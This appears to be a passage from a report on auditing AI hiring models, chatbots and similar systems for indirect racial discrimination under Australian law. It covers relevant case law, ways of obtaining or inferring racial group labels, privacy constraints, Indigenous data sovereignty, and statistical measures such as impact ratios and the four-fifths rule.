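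If the model only makes a recommendation, the auditor needs to know how often people depart from it. In the hiring example, 6,160 applicants scored below 70. If recruiters advanced 60 of them anyway, or about 1%, the score was still a requirement in practice. If they advanced 2,000, it would be more accurate to say that applicants had to score at least 70 or impress a recruiter. The deployer could then cite *Perera* and argue that the score was only one consideration.

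A policy document that calls a score "advisory" is weak evidence of how recruiters use it. The auditor should compare the model's recommendations with the final outcomes, checking how often recruiters advance people with low scores and reject people with high ones. If recruiters advance low scorers from one racial group much more often than equally low scorers from another, their own choices may be direct discrimination. Looking only at the combined results of the model and the recruiters could hide this, because a fair model with biased overrides can produce the same totals as a biased model with fair overrides.

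A chatbot that handles some dialects badly replies to everyone rather than selecting people, but its replies are less useful to some. Under *Waters*, the requirement can be implicit. Here, customers have to write in standard English to get useful help. The Full Federal Court accepted a similar description in *Catholic Education Office v Clarke* (2004), a disability case in which a school had offered a deaf boy a place, but he would have had to take part in lessons without a sign-language interpreter.

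*Clarke* and *Nojin* both suggest that a court would look beyond whether someone could use the service at all. The auditor still has to turn "worse" into a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person gets a correct answer within three attempts. The auditor should choose this test before looking at the results for each group, because otherwise they could easily pick the threshold that gives the largest difference.

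Speech software can be much less accurate for some speakers than for others. In documents that Sheard examined, HireVue, an American video interviewing company, says its transcription gets fewer than 10% of words wrong on average for English speakers in the United States. For non-native speakers from the countries it tested, the rate was between 12% and 22%, with the highest figure for speakers from China. At these rates, a 200-word answer would contain fewer than 20 errors for the American group and about 44 for the Chinese group. These rates don't measure how much the errors lowered anyone's interview score, so an auditor would need to trace their effect on the outcome.

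Text or images that demean a racial group are the hardest to describe as a requirement. Suppose an image generator keeps producing degrading pictures of Aboriginal people. Users don't have to pass any test, and the people in the pictures may never have used the generator. One possible argument, based on McHugh's word "endured", is that Aboriginal users have to put up with the insult to use the service. Even if a court accepted that as a requirement, the complainant would still have to show that it impaired a human right.

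### Which rights the Act protects

Section 9(1A) protects only a "human right or fundamental freedom", and courts have sometimes read those words narrowly. In *Clemens Ebber and Ursula Ebber v Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission* (1995), two German architects challenged Australian regulators' refusal to accept their diplomas. The diplomas came from three-year courses, and the regulators normally expected at least eight semesters. The regulators excused the Ebbers from 13 of 15 examination subjects, but the Ebbers could not pass both of the others.

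Justice Drummond held that the Act protects rights fundamental to a person's existence as a human being, not every right under local law. Having a particular diploma accepted was not one of these fundamental rights. The Convention mentions free choice of employment, but Drummond did not think this entitled people to work as architects whatever their qualifications, and the same reasoning implies that nobody has a human right to pass a hiring model.

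This ruling is a limited obstacle to an audit because Drummond made it when he considered direct discrimination. When he turned to section 9(1A), he thought the Ebbers could have shown the unequal effect with evidence that the regulators accepted six-semester degrees from Canada, held mostly by Canadians, but rejected six-semester diplomas held mostly by Germans. They had no such evidence, which was the main reason their indirect claim failed. They would also have had to prove that the eight-semester rule was unreasonable. An auditor should therefore describe the right as one to seek work on an equal footing, not a right to the outcome itself.

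In a 1998 case cited in the Australian Human Rights Commission's guide, Justice Drummond held that a subsidised housing loan for war veterans fell outside the Act because it was confined to people who had served one nation against others. He distinguished it from social security available to the general community. A model that allocates such a narrow benefit might therefore fall outside section 9(1A), but one that screens people for ordinary welfare payments probably would not.

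In *Iliafi v Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints Australia*, the Full Federal Court considered a church's decision to disband its Samoan-speaking congregations and hold services only in English. It found that the Act did not protect public worship as a group in one's native language. A customer probably could not use section 9(1A) to demand a Samoan-speaking chatbot just because other customers have an English one. The claim would be stronger if the chatbot controlled access to something else, such as medical care or a service open to the public, both of which the Convention mentions.

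*Hagan v Trustees of the Toowoomba Sports Ground Trust* (2000) is the closest case to the demeaning pictures. Stephen Hagan, an Aboriginal man, asked the trustees of a Queensland sports ground to remove a racial slur from the name of a stand, which honoured a white footballer with that nickname. Drummond also decided this case, and held that the Act did not protect personal sensitivities. It made an act against an individual unlawful only if it treated that person differently and less advantageously than people outside their racial group. An appeal failed in 2001. The United Nations committee on racial discrimination later called the word offensive and recommended its removal, but the committee's opinions do not bind Australian courts.

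Under *Hagan*, section 9(1A) is unlikely to cover images or text that do no more than insult a group. Sheard calls such stereotyping and stigma "representation" harms. They can become relevant if they affect a protected right, as racist remarks at work did in the Qantas case. A workplace assistant that regularly insulted Aboriginal staff would therefore be a better subject for a claim than a public image generator.

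Section 18C of the Act separately prohibits public acts done because of race that are reasonably likely to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate people. Section 9(1A) can't be used to establish the link to race, because it applies only "for the purposes of this Part", meaning Part II, and section 18C is in Part IIA. An auditor who finds demeaning output should report it, but separately from any finding of indirect discrimination.

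### Who requires people to comply

Section 9(1A) applies only if a person "requires another person to comply". A company counts as a person in law, but software does not. Sheard argued that this leaves a gap in the rules on direct discrimination, which assume that a person treats someone badly because of race. If a model rejects applicants without human involvement, it is not clear that any person has done so. The rules that make employers liable for their staff and agents don't close this gap, because software is neither.

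A tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), adds to the doubt. A tax officer had used a computer template to send a letter that seemed to release a taxpayer from interest on a debt. Two of three appeal judges held that the letter was not a "decision" under the tax law, because it did not reflect a human mental process. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how technology changes decision-making. If the majority's reasoning applied to discrimination law, a deployer might argue that nobody had decided to reject a low-scoring applicant.

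This argument is much weaker against a claim under section 9(1A), which does not mention a decision. The unlawful act is "requiring such compliance". An employer does that when it sends applicants to the system and arranges for only those who score at least 70 to advance, even if no human looks at the individual results. An auditor should therefore examine the choices people made in setting up those arrangements. The auditor should still record who approved the system and when, because a complaint may also include direct discrimination.

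Sheard wanted Parliament to remove any doubt about this. One model is section 495A of the *Migration Act 1958*, which treats decisions by certain computer programs as the minister's own. In 2021 the Commission proposed a broader rule that would presume an organisation liable for its decisions, including automated ones. Sheard supported the idea but preferred a rule written for discrimination law, with a defence for organisations that took reasonable precautions, such as an audit.

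The deployer is usually the obvious party to hold responsible. In *Nojin*, the Commonwealth administered the wage tool, but the Federal Court of Australia declared that the two employers had imposed the requirement. The Commonwealth had to pay the costs, and had agreed to bear any liability of Nojin's employer, which was in liquidation. The *Second Further Amended Statement of Claim* in a later group claim over the same tool also described the requirement as imposed by each worker's employer. An employer that buys a model is in a similar position, because it still requires applicants to take the test, even though the test is somebody else's.

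A vendor may also require compliance if it controls access to the job. A careers coach told Sheard that many graduate employers buy personality tests from the same vendor and that a candidate's score with one employer then applies to the others. The candidate could retake the test only when applying for a new role after twelve months. One person's account can't show how common this is, but a candidate shut out this way would have a good argument that the vendor set the terms along with the employers.

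A vendor that does not impose the requirement itself may still be liable under section 17, which covers inciting, assisting or promoting an unlawful act. A vendor that recommends a cut-off after seeing that it excludes far more people from one racial group would be at risk. One that supplied general-purpose software and knew nothing of its use would have a better defence, although section 17 does not say what the helper must know. Assisting also requires an unlawful act, so a vendor is not liable under this section if the deployer's requirement was reasonable.

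Section 18A, on liability for employees and agents, is more relevant to the people who use or supply the model than to the model itself. The employer may be liable for the acts of a recruiter who changes a filter or an outside agency that screens applicants on its behalf. Whether a vendor is also an agent would depend on what it does for the employer. Selling a licence is probably not enough, but running the whole selection process might be.

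### What Australian recruiters control

Contracts and user manuals don't always show who makes these choices. For the 2025 study, Sheard interviewed 23 people between March 2022 and March 2023, including 18 recruiters, two careers coaches, an AI expert and two employees of a large AI developer. Thirteen of the recruiters had used AI hiring systems. Sheard also analysed published documents from HireVue and Sapia, another vendor.

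Most of the recruiters said they set many of the parameters themselves. They chose keywords, wrote screening questions and told the system which answers were good or bad. One gave candidates 30 seconds for warm-up questions in a video interview and two minutes for questions about their behaviour. Another described hiring managers who wanted to see only people with a grade average of 95 or more, and then nobody looked at the rest. The employer added each of these requirements to whatever the vendor had built.

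The recruiters also influenced the models. One employer gave high performers in its call centre a behavioural test, built a profile of the ideal person from the results, and interviewed only candidates who matched it. Another put its 50 best graduates through the model. Some recruiters worked with vendors to customise a model, while others accepted one the vendor had already built. When a model was customised, the employer helped decide what a high score meant, so it could hardly attribute the score entirely to the vendor.

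Vendors sometimes imposed requirements that recruiters did not know about. Sheard cites a 2021 investigation that found LinkedIn had been automatically filtering out candidates whose profiles listed a different country from the job's. An auditor who interviewed only the employer's staff would have missed that filter. To find it, the auditor would have had to compare the applications LinkedIn received with those it passed on.

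The study is small, and Sheard found the participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn and recommendations, so it can't show how often employers do any of these things. It also relies on the participants' own descriptions, and several of the harms they mentioned were imagined rather than measured. It is less helpful on numerical cut-offs than on filters and time limits. It shows that employers control much of the selection process, but an auditor still has to find out who set the cut-off at 70.

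The system's settings and change log are the best places to look, followed by the vendor's setup advice. It may turn out that 70 was the vendor's default and nobody at the employer considered changing it. The employer would still be the one requiring applicants to reach it, and would have to explain in court why it had accepted the vendor's number. Two recruiters in Sheard's study had at least asked their vendors whether accents would disadvantage candidates. The vendors assured them that the software handled accents well, but gave no evidence.

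## Identifying racial groups when no labels were recorded

After stating the requirement, an auditor has to find out which racial groups the applicants belong to. The employer in the hiring example never asked applicants about race, so it has no group labels (records or estimates of each person's racial group).

Without labels, everyone involved can miss an unequal effect. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose website refuses loans automatically. A rejected customer cannot see whether the bank refuses one group more often than others, and the bank may not know either.

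### Which groups the Act recognises

The Act does not define race, colour, descent, national origin or ethnic origin, so the definitions come from court decisions. Judges give "race" its popular meaning. The main authority is *King-Ansell v Police* (1979), a New Zealand case that the Full Federal Court has cited with approval. The court in that case rejected a genetic test, and Justice Richardson asked whether the members of a group see themselves, and whether other people see them, as having a particular historical identity in terms of their colour or origins. A question on a form captures only how people see themselves, while a guess based on someone's name is closer to how others see them.

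In *King-Ansell*, the court treated Jewish people in New Zealand as a group with common ethnic origins. The House of Lords reached a similar conclusion about Sikhs in *Mandla v Dowell Lee*. It looked for a group with a long shared history and its own cultural tradition. A common language, literature or religion can help but is not essential. The position of Muslims is less clear. A 1994 government memorandum suggested that the Act covers them, but British tribunals had decided that Muslims were not an ethnic group because their faith is found in so many nations. No Australian court had settled the point by 2016, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's guide.

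A racial group can be narrower than the categories on most forms. *Williams v Tandanya Cultural Centre* (2001) arose from a dispute among the Kaurna, an Aboriginal people of South Australia. Federal Magistrate Driver held that the Act protects particular Aboriginal peoples as well as Aboriginal people in general. If a form has one box for all Aboriginal people, an auditor could miss that a requirement affects one people much more than another.

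A category can also be too broad. In *Philip v New South Wales* (2011), Federal Magistrate Lloyd-Jones called the term "African" a "gross oversimplification", because Africa is not home to a single racial group. An auditor who finds that African applicants do badly has a good reason to investigate, but a complainant would probably have to name a narrower group. Narrower groups contain fewer people, so figures for them are less reliable. If the 1,000 group members in the hiring example were split evenly among 20 peoples, each would have only 50 applicants.

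National origin is fixed at birth, unlike citizenship, which can change. In *Commonwealth v McEvoy* (1999), the Department of Defence refused to employ a man named Stamatov because he had lived and worked in Bulgaria, where Australia could not carry out meaningful security checks. Justice von Doussa held that the refusal had nothing to do with his national origin, because anyone who had spent their adult life in Bulgaria would have had the same problem. An auditor studying national origin therefore needs to know where people and their parents were born, because passports and past addresses are not enough to establish it.

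The ruling in *Jin v University of Queensland* that immigrant status falls outside section 9(1A) also affects the choice of data. People born overseas and people born in Australia are easy to compare, but they are not racial groups. People born overseas include migrants from both London and Lagos, and people born in Australia include Aboriginal people and the children of those migrants.

### What Australian records contain

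The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) standards on cultural and language diversity, issued in 1999, encourage organisations to record birthplace and language. The minimum set of questions, as listed by the data registry Aristotle Metadata, covers country of birth, the main language other than English spoken at home, and proficiency in spoken English. A question on ancestry is optional.

Organisations do not apply these standards consistently. FECCA (2024), the national federation of ethnic communities' councils, recommended making data collection consistent and comparable across the country. Diversity Council Australia, an employer body, says in its *2026 Census Topic Consultation* that employers also have no widely used standard for measuring the cultural diversity of their workforces.

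| What the record contains | Closest category in the Act | Whom it can miss or misplace |
|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander origin | Race | Members of a particular Aboriginal people |
| Country of birth | National origin | Australian-born children of migrants, and minorities within the country of birth |
| Language spoken at home | Ethnic origin | People who speak English at home |
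| Ancestry | Ethnic origin or descent | People who answer "Australian" |
| Citizenship | None | Anyone whose citizenship differs from their national origin |

Country of birth can hide large differences between groups. Stanaway, Zhu and colleagues, in *Using linked Census ancestry data to examine all-cause mortality by ethnicity*, reported that only 27% of people with Lebanese ancestry in the 2021 census were born in Lebanon. The researchers linked the 2016 census to five years of death registrations, covering 20.3 million people, and compared ways of grouping them. Polynesian men had 928 deaths per 100,000 person-years when grouped by ancestry but 724 when grouped by country of birth, and their higher mortality no longer showed up. An audit that relied on birthplace could miss an unequal effect in the same way.

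The latest census, held on 11 August 2026, had no question called "ethnicity", although the immigration minister had announced four years earlier that it would count Australians by ethnicity. The ABS's *2026 Census topics and data release plan* (2025) lists Indigenous origin, birthplace, parents' birthplace, language and ancestry among the final topics. People could report up to four ancestries, up from two in 2021. The first results are due in June 2027, so auditors who want to know the make-up of a suburb still have to use the 2021 figures.

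The ABS's *2025 Minor Review of Australian Standard Classification of Cultural and Ethnic Groups* describes ancestry as the cultural heritage or ethnic origin that a person identifies with, or to which their forebears are attached. These are two different things, and a person's answer could depend on which one they had in mind. Someone whose great-grandparents came from China could reasonably write "Chinese", "Australian" or both. Stanaway and colleagues put non-Indigenous people who answered only "Australian" in an Anglo-Celtic group, because most of them probably have British or Irish forebears.

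An auditor also has to decide how to classify people who report several ancestries. A person with Samoan and English ancestry could count in both groups, in the Samoan group only, or in a separate mixed group. Stanaway and colleagues gave priority to minority identities. If they had used the standard ancestry groupings instead of their own, the rate for Polynesian men would have been 853. Because this choice can change the result, the auditor should make it before looking at the outcomes.

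### What privacy law allows

The *Privacy Act 1988* covers most federal agencies and private employers with an annual turnover above $3 million. Under the Act, information about racial or ethnic origin is sensitive, and an organisation usually needs the person's consent to collect it. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), updated its guidance on collection in May 2026. According to the OAIC's *Chapter 3 APP 3 Collection of solicited personal information*, consent must be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and an organisation generally should not treat a failure to object as consent.

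These rules also apply to guessing someone's race. Under the guidance, inferring personal information counts as collecting it. The law's definition of personal information includes opinions, true or not, so a wrong guess can still be covered.

The OAIC's *Chapter B Key concepts* explains that a surname associated with a particular ethnic origin is not sensitive information on that basis alone, because it does not clearly indicate the person's origin. It is less clear how the law would treat an estimate that an applicant has a 60% chance of being Vietnamese. Such estimates look more like opinions about racial origin than surnames do, so it is safer to treat them as sensitive information.

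Even with consent, the information must be reasonably necessary for the organisation's work. The OAIC warns that collecting information about all job applicants may be excessive if the employer needs it only for those on the shortlist. An employer doing an audit has a better reason to include everyone, because it cannot calculate a selection rate from the successful applicants alone. But it would still have to consider whether it could do the audit with less information, or with data that does not identify anyone.

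Two exceptions in the Privacy Act offer limited help. The first lets private employers use records about current and former staff for purposes directly related to their employment without following the Act, but it does not cover rejected applicants. The second lets an organisation collect sensitive information without consent if a law requires or authorises it. The OAIC thinks the law must do so in clear and direct language, and the Racial Discrimination Act does not require employers to record anyone's race.

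### Asking applicants

The simplest way to get labels is to ask people for them. *Collecting employee diversity information to advance workplace gender equality* (2025), a guide from the federal Workplace Gender Equality Agency (WGEA), includes sample questions on Indigenous status, cultural background, language and country of birth. People can select several cultural backgrounds or "Prefer not to say". Employers don't have to report the answers to the agency.

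The guide distinguishes anonymous answers, which nobody can link to a person, from confidential ones, which a few authorised people can. An audit normally needs confidential answers, because the auditor has to match each person's answer with their score and outcome. An anonymous staff survey might show that few employees are Aboriginal, but not whether the model rejected Aboriginal applicants. It is better to ask people when they apply, keep their answers from recruiters, and let only the auditor link those answers to the scores and outcomes.

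Some people won't answer. Employers told WGEA that voluntary questions leave gaps in the data, and other participants in its consultation said that people feared discrimination. Missing answers are a bigger problem if they are related to the outcome. Suppose 240 of a group's 1,000 members were selected, and 150 of them answer, along with 350 of the 760 who weren't selected. The group's selection rate appears to be 30%, when it is really 24%. If everyone else's rate is correctly measured at 40%, the impact ratio appears to be 0.75 instead of 0.60. This could easily happen if the employer asks the questions after telling people the result.

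### Linking records through a third party

Another organisation may already have records of the applicants' race. The employer could send it each applicant's name, address, date of birth, code number and outcome. The organisation would match the applicants with its own records and return only totals, such as 240 successes among 1,000 members of a racial group, so the employer would never learn any individual's race.

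The mortality study shows how much can be learned by linking records to the census, but an ordinary employer can't expect to repeat it. The ABS restricts detailed census records to approved users of its secure DataLab, so the employer would probably need a research partner and official approval. Migrants who arrived after the last census would be missing from the match, and they could be the people a hiring model treats worst. Privacy law generally requires an organisation to collect personal information from the person concerned unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. The employer should therefore plan the link before applications open and ask applicants to agree to it.

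### Inferring race from names and addresses

An auditor who has only names and addresses can use them to estimate each person's racial group. The best-known method is Bayesian improved surname geocoding, which American regulators have used to examine lenders that do not record race. It starts with the share of people with the person's surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts those shares based on where the person lives.

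Let $s$ be a surname, $g$ a small area and $r$ a racial group. The estimated probability that a person belongs to group $r$ is

$$P(r \mid s,g)=\frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}.$$

The term $P(g \mid r)$ is the share of the group's members who live in that area. The denominator sums over all the groups, so the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within a racial group. This is not quite true, since families and people from the same town often settle near one another.

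Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to the group. The applicant's suburb is home to 3% of the group's members and 0.5% of everyone else. The estimate is

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.03}{0.40 \times 0.03 + 0.60 \times 0.005}=0.80.$$

If the method is well calibrated, about 80 out of 100 applicants with an estimated 80% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it, but the method cannot identify which 20 do not. An auditor can classify everyone above 50% as a member, or count each of these applicants as 0.8 of a member. Counting fractions preserves more information but does not remove the errors.

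American surname tables are a poor fit for Australia. The table from the 2010 United States census uses American categories, so it counts most people with Lebanese surnames as white and combines Chinese, Indian and Samoan people in one Asian and Pacific Islander category. It has no category for Aboriginal people. Even where the categories match, the percentages depend on who migrated to the United States, so a surname that is mostly Korean there could be mostly Chinese in Australia.

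An Australian auditor could get the geographic half of the formula from census figures on ancestry by area. The surname half is harder because the ABS's list of planned 2026 census products does not include a table of surnames by ancestry.

The method would work especially badly for Aboriginal people, many of whom have British surnames. Suppose that 3% of people with a certain surname are Aboriginal, and that Aboriginal people are four times as likely as others to live in the applicant's suburb. The estimate is still only

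$$\frac{0.03 \times 4}{0.03 \times 4 + 0.97}\approx 0.11.$$

An auditor who flags people above 50% would miss every Aboriginal applicant with that name and suburb.

### How wrong labels hide an unequal effect

Labelling errors usually make groups look more alike than they are. In the hiring example, suppose the auditor flags 1,000 applicants as group members, but only 500 of them are. The other 500 members are among the 9,000 applicants the auditor did not flag. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to the outcome, so 24% of members and 40% of others get through, whether or not the auditor labelled them correctly.

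| Auditor's label | Actual members who got through | Others who got through | Measured selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a member | 120 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 320 of 1,000, or 32% |
| Not flagged | 120 of 500 | 3,400 of 8,500 | 3,520 of 9,000, or 39.1% |

The measured impact ratio is 0.82, but the true ratio is 0.60. This error could change the auditor's conclusion, because under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

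If $p$ is the share of flagged people who are members, and $u$ is the share of unflagged people who are members, then

$$\text{measured gap}=(p-u)\times\text{true gap}.$$

Here $p$ is 0.50 and $u$ is about 0.056, so the true gap of 16 percentage points shrinks to about 7. An auditor who knew $p$ and $u$, perhaps from asking a random sample of applicants, could divide the measured gap by $p - u$ to recover the 16 points.

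That correction fails if the errors are related to the outcome. Suppose the method finds members who have distinctive names and live near many other members, and these people also get lower scores. Only 80 of the 500 correctly flagged members get through, compared with 160 of the 500 whom the auditor missed. The true ratio is still 0.60, but the measured ratio is now 0.71. The same correction would produce rates of 15% and 41%, and a ratio of 0.37, so the auditor would go from underestimating the disparity to greatly overestimating it.

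If the model itself uses addresses, errors in estimating race are likely to be related to the model's outcomes, because a suburb can affect both the estimate of someone's race and that person's score. An auditor should check the estimates against self-reported answers from a sample of successful and rejected applicants, and compare the error rates between the two groups.

### Giving a range when the labels are uncertain

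An auditor can report a range instead of assuming that errors and outcomes are unrelated. Kallus, Mao and Zhou show how in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2022). They consider an auditor with two sets of records, one containing outcomes and clues to race such as names and areas, and the other containing the same clues and race itself. No record contains both race and the outcome, so different selection rates can fit the same data.

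Take a set of $n$ applicants with the same clues, of whom $k$ got through and $m$ are group members. The auditor knows these totals but not how many of the members got through. That number, $x$, must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;k+m-n)\;\le\;x\;\le\;\min(k,m).$$

In each set of applicants, the number of successful members of the racial group can't exceed the number of successful applicants or the number of members. If there are more successful applicants than non-members, at least the difference must be members. Adding up these limits across all the sets and dividing by the total number of members gives the group's lowest and highest possible selection rates.

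For the flagged applicants in the hiring example, $n$ is 1,000, $k$ is 320 and $m$ is 500, so anywhere from 0 to 320 members could have got through. For the unflagged applicants, the range is 0 to 500. The result is almost useless, as the first row of this table shows. The second row assumes much better labels, with 950 members among the 1,000 flagged applicants, and the same true selection rates.

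| Members among the 1,000 flagged | Possible selection rate for the group | Possible impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% to 82% | 0 to 2.44 |
| 950 | 19.8% to 29.8% | 0.49 to 0.76 |

With the better labels, the auditor can say that the group did worse without knowing exactly which applicants belong to it. That would be far more useful to a complainant than a range that includes both total exclusion and a large advantage. Dividing applicants into more sets, for example by surname and suburb, can also narrow the range.

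These limits still depend on knowing how many members of a group are in each set. Census figures describe a suburb's residents, who may be quite different from the people who apply for a particular job. If 10% of residents belong to a group, the share among applicants from that suburb could be higher or lower.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2025) used a similar approach on a real system. The US Internal Revenue Service does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated it from names and addresses. They then calculated two estimates of the racial gap in audit rates, one that would be too low and one that would be too high under certain assumptions about how the labelling errors related to audits. They tested those assumptions on taxpayers whose race they could find in voter records. They estimated that the service audited Black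 taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

An Australian auditor would find this hard to copy because the American researchers had a large surname table and voter records that included race. Without similar data, the auditor would have to ask a sample of people to report their own race, and the sample would have to be large enough to include members of small groups.

### Testing with made-up applicants and volunteers

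Matched test applications avoid the need to label real applicants. A tester sends pairs of applications that are the same except for one feature, such as a name associated with a particular racial group. If the employer advances one version more often than the other, that feature probably explains the difference.

However, the test measures only the effect of the feature that the tester changed. A hiring model that never receives names would give both applications the same score, even though the true impact ratio was 0.60. The tester could change a suburb or an overseas qualification instead, but would first have to suspect that it mattered. Made-up applicants can't bring a claim, but the results can support a real applicant's case. A difference caused by a name alone might also be better evidence of direct discrimination.

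Systems that analyse faces need tests on real people. Comparing racial groups is worthwhile because facial recognition is generally less accurate for minority racial groups, as the Australian Human Rights Commission noted in its 2024 submission. In 2025 the Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial tested products that check or estimate people's ages. According to its preliminary findings, developers had trained age-analysis systems on too little data about Indigenous people, but there was no substantial difference in outcomes for First Nations participants.

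Such a finding is more reassuring when the test has more participants. Suppose a product wrongly turns away 5 out of 50 First Nations adults. The 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is about 4% to 21%. If the rate for everyone else is 10%, the test can't rule out that the product wrongly turns away First Nations adults at twice that rate. Testing more people with dark skin would not fully solve this, because many Aboriginal people have light skin.

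### Indigenous control of the data

An audit should not label people as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander just because it is technically possible. Governments and employers have used data about Indigenous people to justify assimilation, displacement and the removal of children. WGEA's guide reports that many people still feel unsafe identifying themselves at work because of this history. The families suing New South Wales over its child protection tools would have particular reason to distrust another system that labels them without asking.

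Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander participants in the agency's consultation stressed data sovereignty, meaning that their communities should be able to own, create and manage data about themselves, and that the data should reflect what matters to them. The National Indigenous Australians Agency has a framework for applying this in government. The framework does not bind private employers, but WGEA suggests that they follow its approach.

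An auditor should therefore involve an Indigenous organisation before anyone creates the labels. The organisation should help decide whether to ask people their identity or infer it, whether to distinguish particular peoples, who can see the records, and what the auditor can publish. The mortality researchers went some way towards this by including an Aboriginal academic on their expert panel and leaving the question of how to identify Indigenous people in the data to a separate paper led by Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander researchers.

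A deployer could easily use these concerns as an excuse not to look for discrimination. Asking for advice and then doing nothing protects no one. If an Indigenous organisation objects to inferred labels, the deployer should offer to pay for a voluntary study that the organisation helps to run. If that isn't possible either, the auditor should report that there is no result for Indigenous applicants, and not fill the gap by counting them as part of a general minority group.

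## Measuring the unequal effect and choosing a definition of fairness

An auditor who has group labels can calculate selection rates by division. In the hiring example, the rates are 24% for the group and 40% for everyone else, so the impact ratio is 0.60. It is harder to decide which people to count and how much a ratio of 0.60 proves.

### Choosing the pool

The pool is the set of people within which the auditor compares racial groups. The obvious choice is everyone who applied, but either side in a dispute could argue for a different pool. Suppose the job is in nursing, 400 of the group's applicants and 6,000 of the other applicants are registered nurses, and everyone who advanced was registered. Suppose also that the employer recruits from a city of 500,000 adults, 25,000 of whom belong to the group.

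| Pool | Group members who advanced | Others who advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 3,600 of 9,000 (40%) | 0.60 |
| Registered applicants | 240 of 400 (60%) | 3,600 of 6,000 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Adults in the city | 240 of 25,000 (0.96%) | 3,600 of 475,000 (0.76%) | 1.27 |

The model made the same decisions in every row. The gap disappears among registered nurses. Among the city's adults, the group seems to have an advantage, but only because its members were about twice as likely as other residents to apply.

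If the law allows only registered nurses to do the job, the employer had to reject unregistered applicants whatever they scored, so leaving them out of the pool shows more accurately what the model did. If registration is only the employer's preference, leaving them out hides the effect of a condition that a complainant may want to challenge. An auditor should therefore remove people from the pool only if the employer could not have hired them.

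Population figures are most useful when a requirement discourages people from applying, because those people never appear in the employer's records. But the figures also reflect how many people wanted the job. The judges in *Australian Medical Council v Wilson* disagreed about how wide the comparison could be, so the auditor should report results for more than one pool and choose the main one before seeing the outcomes.

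Figures are of little use without a pool to compare them with. In *Sharma v Legal Aid Queensland* (2001), a lawyer who had missed out on senior jobs pointed out that few of the employer's staff came from non-English-speaking backgrounds. Justice Kiefel, quoted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's guide, accepted that statistics can help to show why people are not advancing, and referred to a British case about a racial group's high rate of failure to win promotion. But she could conclude from Sharma's figures only that the number of such staff was small. The figures did not show how many people had applied and failed. Sharma's claim was of direct discrimination, but the figures would also have had this weakness under section 9(1A).

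### A claim that failed for lack of figures

The missing comparison decided *AB v New South Wales* (2005). A selective high school admitted only Australian or New Zealand citizens and permanent residents of Australia. In reasons quoted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Federal Discrimination Law 2005 Supplement* (2006), Federal Magistrate Driver accepted that places were scarce and that the state could try to choose pupils who were likely to finish school. But he thought it could do so by requiring pupils to have applied for permanent residency or citizenship. The boy had lived in Australia for ten years and was seeking residency. Driver acknowledged that a reasonable alternative does not by itself make a requirement unreasonable, but after weighing the circumstances he found the school's requirement "unnecessarily restrictive".

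The boy had therefore won the argument that Siddiqui lost in the medical examination case. But the boy lost on the comparison with people of Australian or New Zealand national origin, because Driver had no evidence that they were better able to meet the requirement.

Most people of Australian origin are presumably citizens, so the size of the gap depends on how many people of Romanian origin in the pool are citizens or permanent residents. Worldwide, hardly anyone of Romanian origin is an Australian citizen, but among children living in New South Wales, most might be citizens or permanent residents. Census tables on ancestry and citizenship would have helped, although the census does not ask about permanent residence.

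The Australian Human Rights Commission's later guide instead attributes the result to the requirement being about citizenship and not national origin. If that was the reason, better figures might not have saved the claim. But Driver himself described the problem as a "question of evidence", so an auditor should support even a gap that looks obvious with figures.

### The American four-fifths rule

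The Act does not set a threshold for how large a gap must be. Sheard found no threshold in other Australian discrimination statutes or in the cases, and noted that judges have been reluctant to insist on expert statistics. A complainant with modest figures could therefore still succeed, but a deployer can't be sure that any particular ratio is safe.

American regulators did set a threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The ratio of 0.60 in the hiring example is well below that threshold.

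The American rule compares each group with the most successful one, so the ratio can change if the 9,000 other applicants include groups with different selection rates. Suppose 3,000 of them belong to a group with a selection rate of 50%, and the other 6,000 have a rate of 35%. Their combined rate is still 40%, but the ratio under the American rule is 24/50, or 0.48. Justice Heerey's test in *Australian Medical Council v Wilson* uses the overall selection rate, which is 38.4% here, so the ratio is 0.63. An auditor should always state which comparison a ratio uses.

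Comparing the ratio with 0.80 can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out. Selection rates of 8% and 10% give a ratio of exactly 0.80, as do rates of 72% and 90%, but the gap is 2 percentage points in the first case and 18 in the second.

The ratio can also look very different if the auditor compares failure rates instead of pass rates. Suppose, using invented figures for *AB*, that 95% of Romanian-origin children in the state met the residence requirement, compared with 99.9% of Australian-origin children. The impact ratio is 0.95, well above four-fifths. But the requirement excluded 5% of the Romanian-origin children and only 0.1% of the Australian-origin children, which makes the first group 50 times as likely to be excluded. When nearly everyone meets a requirement, failure rates give a better idea of which group it disadvantages.

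Changing the cut-off also changes the ratio, even if the model and the applicants stay the same. Suppose that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. Selection rates of 24% and 40% then imply that the group's average score is about 0.45 standard deviations lower. With that difference, the ratios at three cut-offs would be:

| Others who advance | Group members who advance | Impact ratio |
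|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 0.81 |
| 40% | 24% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 1.8% | 0.36 |

A vendor that tested its model at a generous cut-off could truthfully report that the model passed the four-fifths rule. A deployer with few vacancies might then use the same model at a strict cut-off and exclude most of the group.

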